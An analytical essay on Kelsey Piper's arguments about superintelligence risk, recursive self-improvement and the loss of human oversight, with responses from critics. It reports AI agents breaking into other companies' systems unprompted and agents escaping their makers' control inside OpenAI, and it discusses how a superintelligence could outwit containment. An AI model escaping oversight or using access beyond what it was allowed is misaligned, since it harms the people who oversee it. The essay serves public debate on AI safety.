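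In its *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. Trouble at one company then reduces the other's income. The committee warned that such connections make stress in one area more likely to spread to another. It also credited AI investment with supporting global growth, and found that the British financial system had been resilient so far.

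## Piper's case against building superintelligence

Piper was willing to tolerate a ruinous race between AI companies, but not one that could lead to an AI capable of killing everyone. She had set out her views on that danger in September 2025, soon after joining The Argument, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, her review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky has warned about AI for almost two decades and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of which Soares is president. They argue that if any company builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans at essentially every intellectual task, including long-term planning, everyone on Earth will die.

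Piper reviewed the book as someone who knows and likes Yudkowsky, agrees with about half of it, and had been arguing with him about the other half for years. She thought the only question worth a reader's time was whether the book's claim is true, so she broke the argument into its premises. She found three that Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length, and two more that they need but barely defend.

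| Premise | Defended in the book? | Piper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to | At length | True |
| It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect | At length | Uncertain |
| All existing plans to prevent this are doomed | At length | Today's methods are not enough, but the rest is unproven |
| Nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals | Barely | Unproven, and the source of most intelligent disagreement |
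| Waiting for more warning signs makes no sense | Barely | Unproven |

Piper considered the two neglected premises unproven, but wrote that she could not call them fatally flawed, though she wished she could. Other reviewers made similar complaints. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found that Yudkowsky and Soares had not fully explained some of their premises. A reviewer for Lawfare, which covers law and national security, listed three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Piper would not have considered the second question open.

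### Why humans could not contain it

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans facing a superintelligence to an army of the 1800s facing a modern one, or to other animals facing humans. Piper, who is a parent, prefers to compare humans to small children. A child might lie to one parent about what the other said, not realizing that parents can text each other, or plan to trap the parents in their room and eat ice cream without knowing what it would take to keep them there. Children lose these contests because they can't tell which details will give them away, and Piper thinks human plans to imprison or trick a superintelligence would fail for the same reason.

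Piper noted in a footnote that the comparison to a parent and a four-year-old makes a stronger claim than the one to animals. The gap between a parent and a four-year-old is much smaller than the gap between a human and a chimpanzee, so if it is enough to stop the child from controlling the parent, an AI would not have to be godlike to escape human control.

The comparison is incomplete, because parents own the house, whereas humans would start out owning the computers and the off switch. Piper answered that people would not use these advantages carefully. The United States can't keep its own valuable chips from being sold to China, and people all over the world already copy AI output and run it on their computers unsupervised. This part of her case is about human carelessness, so it holds even if the gap in intelligence is modest.

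A reader objected in a comment at The Argument that intelligence does not bring control over every less intelligent species. Humans largely decide how many horses there are, but not how many malaria mosquitoes. This is a better objection to the book's comparison than to Piper's, because mosquitoes survive by breeding quickly, not by outplanning anyone. Still, it is a useful reminder that failing to contain a superintelligence and going extinct are separate steps, and Piper's example of her children establishes only the first.

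### What it would want

The second step depends on what the AI wants. Piper agreed that an AI would not have to hate people to kill them. Many large projects would kill them as a side effect, for example by using up the atmosphere's oxygen or releasing a lot of waste heat. Survival therefore depends on alignment, which means getting an AI to want and do what its makers intend.

AI companies already push their models toward the behavior they want, with mixed results. OpenAI keeps adjusting how much ChatGPT flatters its users, and Piper thought it would be foolish to trust the same methods with a superintelligence. But training does make some behavior reliable, such as answering "four" every time someone asks for 2 + 2. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a good outcome requires solving a much harder problem than that. Piper's response was "I mean, maybe." She was uncertain both before and after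 reading their book whether anyone could shape an AI's wants well enough.

She also thought that most people who reject the book are imagining a much better ChatGPT, which would help to cure cancer and invent cheap clean energy without having any aims of its own, rather than imagining that they would outwit a hostile machine. If companies can build that and stop there, her argument about parents and children does not apply. She had some evidence that they would not stop there. Companies are already selling AI agents, and even a chatbot sometimes has to plan its research and recover from errors to answer a question. These examples show AI systems pursuing short-term goals that a user has set, but they are weaker evidence that the systems must acquire long-term goals of their own.

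Yudkowsky and Soares had addressed this in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that they helped to write. It lists goal-oriented behavior among its main claims. It also predicts that AI with human-level generality will lead quickly to superintelligence, citing the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Go is a favorable example because a program can play against itself endlessly and always learns who won. Most research gives slower and less certain answers, as Piper later argued about cancer.

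### A forecast and a policy

Piper guessed that current projects would produce AIs that are superintelligent in some respects but far from generally superintelligent. She could therefore accept the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while doubting that current projects would build it. She gave no date or probability, so nobody can settle whether she was right. The first half of her guess looks right after a year in which AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. But this doesn't favor her view over Yudkowsky and Soares's, since an AI on its way to general superintelligence would probably also surpass people at some things before others.

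Piper wanted the government to forbid attempts to build superintelligence, even if AI companies were exaggerating what they could do. If Microsoft had a nuclear weapons program, she wrote, few people would spend their time arguing that the company was probably exaggerating. She drafted a line for a 2028 presidential candidate: "No company has the right to hand over humanity's future to AIs." She accused chief executives of promising superintelligence to investors while telling Congress that regulation would be premature, and wanted a rule that would stop them from building it and from equivocating about their plans.

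Yudkowsky and Soares go further, calling for a worldwide ban. Governments would enforce it by accounting for every data center, in an arrangement modeled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Piper also wanted the United States to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence, but she doubted that the world would give up so much promised wealth without proof that superintelligence was possible, close and impossible to control. Waiting for proof is safe only if there is time to act on it, and there would be no time if a lab accidentally created superintelligence overnight. Piper called that scenario the weakest part of their book's argument.

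### Recursive self-improvement

Piper discussed extinction again in *Kelsey Piper on Whether AI Will Kill Us All* (2026), a podcast interview released on April 2. The show notes refer listeners to a forecasting tournament for figures on extinction but give no probability from Piper. Soares, by contrast, sees a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

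The interview also covered the risk that AI will make biological weapons easier to build. That risk fits Piper's 2025 forecast well, because an AI that surpassed people only at biology and had no goals of its own could still help someone kill a great many people.

On September 8, 2026, she published *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, about recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. I. J. Good described this idea in a 1964 paper, which jefftk (2026) quotes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion".

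Piper described a version that starts earlier, with AIs that are good at AI research but not necessarily at everything else. Models already write code and act as moderately competent research assistants for the people designing their successors. As the models improve, the companies hand over more of the work, and each new model speeds up development of the next. Eventually hundreds of thousands of AI agents do the research while humans read AI-written summaries. In her illustration, two years of work takes two weeks. In this account, people lose control because there are too few of them to check what the AIs are doing, even if no AI rebels.

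Piper relied heavily on the companies' own words:

- OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Anthropic wrote that it was "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves".
- Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the company's work was internal software engineering.
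- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

These statements are good evidence of what the companies intend and weaker evidence that they will succeed. A share can grow 100-fold only if it starts at 1 percent or less, so OpenAI's figure partly reflects a tiny starting point. Internal software engineering also includes work other than designing new models. Pachocki's expectation is a forecast by someone whose employer benefits if investors believe it. But he also wrote that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable, which a company has less reason to exaggerate and which Piper's argument depends on.

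The word "plan" in Piper's title is open to dispute, because the companies plan to automate research but deny planning to let AIs take charge. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects such denials from Anthropic and OpenAI and concludes that the companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better alternative. That conclusion seems closer to the truth than Piper's title. If she is right about human attention, losing control is a likely result of the plan, but the companies would say they mean to avoid it.

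### Next spring or March 2028

Piper also gave two dates that do not match. In September 2026, she called the handover to AIs the plan for "next spring", meaning the spring of 2027, but a few paragraphs later she quoted OpenAI's statement that it was making strong progress toward "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

She expected the human role to shrink over two years, and both dates fall within that period, so she may have had an earlier stage in mind for 2027. But she did not say so, and the OpenAI statement she quoted supports only the later date. The LessWrong post *ai 161 part 2 every debate on ai* also gives 2028 as OpenAI's target for automating AI research, so March 2028 is the fairer deadline to hold the company to.

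The earlier date became more plausible in November, after the research group METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described many people revising their forecasts in response, including the researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027, according to jefftk. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. If they are right, "next spring" will be nearly correct, though not on the evidence Piper cited.

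### Whether Piper changed her mind

In 2025 Piper doubted that a lab would stumble into superintelligence overnight. In 2026 she warned of extremely fast progress without meaningful human oversight. The two claims are compatible because the first was about a lab that does not know what it is about to build, while the labs in the 2026 essay have announced what they want to build, and one has given a date. The essay also describes a process that speeds up over about two years, which is very fast but still leaves governments some time to act.

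Her opinion of the companies barely changed from 2025 to 2026. In both years she thought they meant what they said, were gambling with everyone's lives, and were getting away with it mainly because the public did not realize what they intended. She also wanted the government to step in both times, though the 2026 subtitle calls for regulating "the people spending billions to build a machine god", which is milder than the flat prohibition she proposed in 2025. Recursive self-improvement was already a worry in her 2018 explainer for Vox.

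The evidence did change, and that made Piper's case more urgent. By September 2026 she could point to AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems without being told to, and to published plans for automating research. In the review she had counted herself among the "centrists" on extinction, who want to study AI as it grows more powerful and promise to support regulation if the danger proves real. Someone with that position ought to write an essay like her 2026 one when warning signs appear.

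But the newer argument weakens the older one. If research speeds up as much as Piper fears, the time left to act after convincing proof of danger could shrink from years to weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares would then be right that waiting is unsafe, even if they were wrong that the danger would arrive overnight. That leaves Piper with less reason to object to a ban before the proof arrives.

### Objections and replies

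In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary by reviewing a year of incidents in which AI agents escaped their makers' control. They were not answering Piper, but the incidents bear on her complaint that they had not shown why waiting was wrong. It favors Piper that the warnings came over several months, from systems well short of superintelligence, and that people could learn from them. However, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and the company did not disclose it until the end of July, so anyone waiting for warning signs is relying on the companies to report them promptly.

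Two critics of extinction warnings responded to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee whose resignation over the danger made national news the same week Piper's essay appeared. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepted that people like Coxon are sincere but saw no reason to believe them, because nearly all of them belong to the same intellectual movement and have talked one another into the same conclusions. This is a fair reason not to count them as independent witnesses. It weakens Piper's essay only a little, because she quotes insiders mostly on what their companies are trying to do, and they are the best available witnesses to that.

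Karpf's other objection is harder for Piper to answer. He doubts that the Trump administration could regulate AI sensibly, and prefers to slow the industry by opposing data centers. Piper addressed her 2025 proposal to a 2028 presidential candidate, but the winner of that election will take office in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. On the schedule she now warns about, her proposal would come too late unless the current government adopted it.

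Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, told readers that AI will not exterminate them and that the companies are the real danger. He accused the industry of "doom marketing", which makes its products sound powerful. Piper had rejected that explanation a year earlier, and Karpf rejects it too. Merchant also wrote that AI systems have done harmful things ultimately because people programmed and directed them to, whereas Piper wrote that they sometimes act without being asked. Merchant is right about who is responsible, and that may be all a regulator needs, but blaming a company doesn't make its agents safer if it can't predict what they will do.

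In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Matthew Yglesias (2026), who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, names Piper as an early influence. He recalls hosting her on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021 to make the case for caring about AI safety. He had taken the issue so seriously since then that he at first missed why Coxon's resignation was news. He then realized that most people assume anyone who truly thought AI was dangerous would quit, and he came to think the public might now listen.

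If so, the months since September test Piper's belief that people would stop the companies if they knew the plan. Four days after her essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. But Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reported that the US and Chinese governments had declined to take up the idea. A few days is too short to judge two governments, but ignorance was probably not their only reason for holding back.

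Hanania (2026), the one critic who answered Piper directly, was responding to a later essay, *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?* In it, she imagined that AI goes well and makes the world hundreds of times richer. She still thought most people might have little to look forward to, and wanted a future they would be eager to live in. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, Hanania called her a good journalist but found the essay annoying, and in his subtitle he told readers to stop demanding the impossible. He seems to imply that nobody has ever steered history, so losing control to AI would change less than she thinks. Until now, however, people have at least made the decisions that nobody coordinated, and under the AI companies' plans, AIs would make some of the most important ones.
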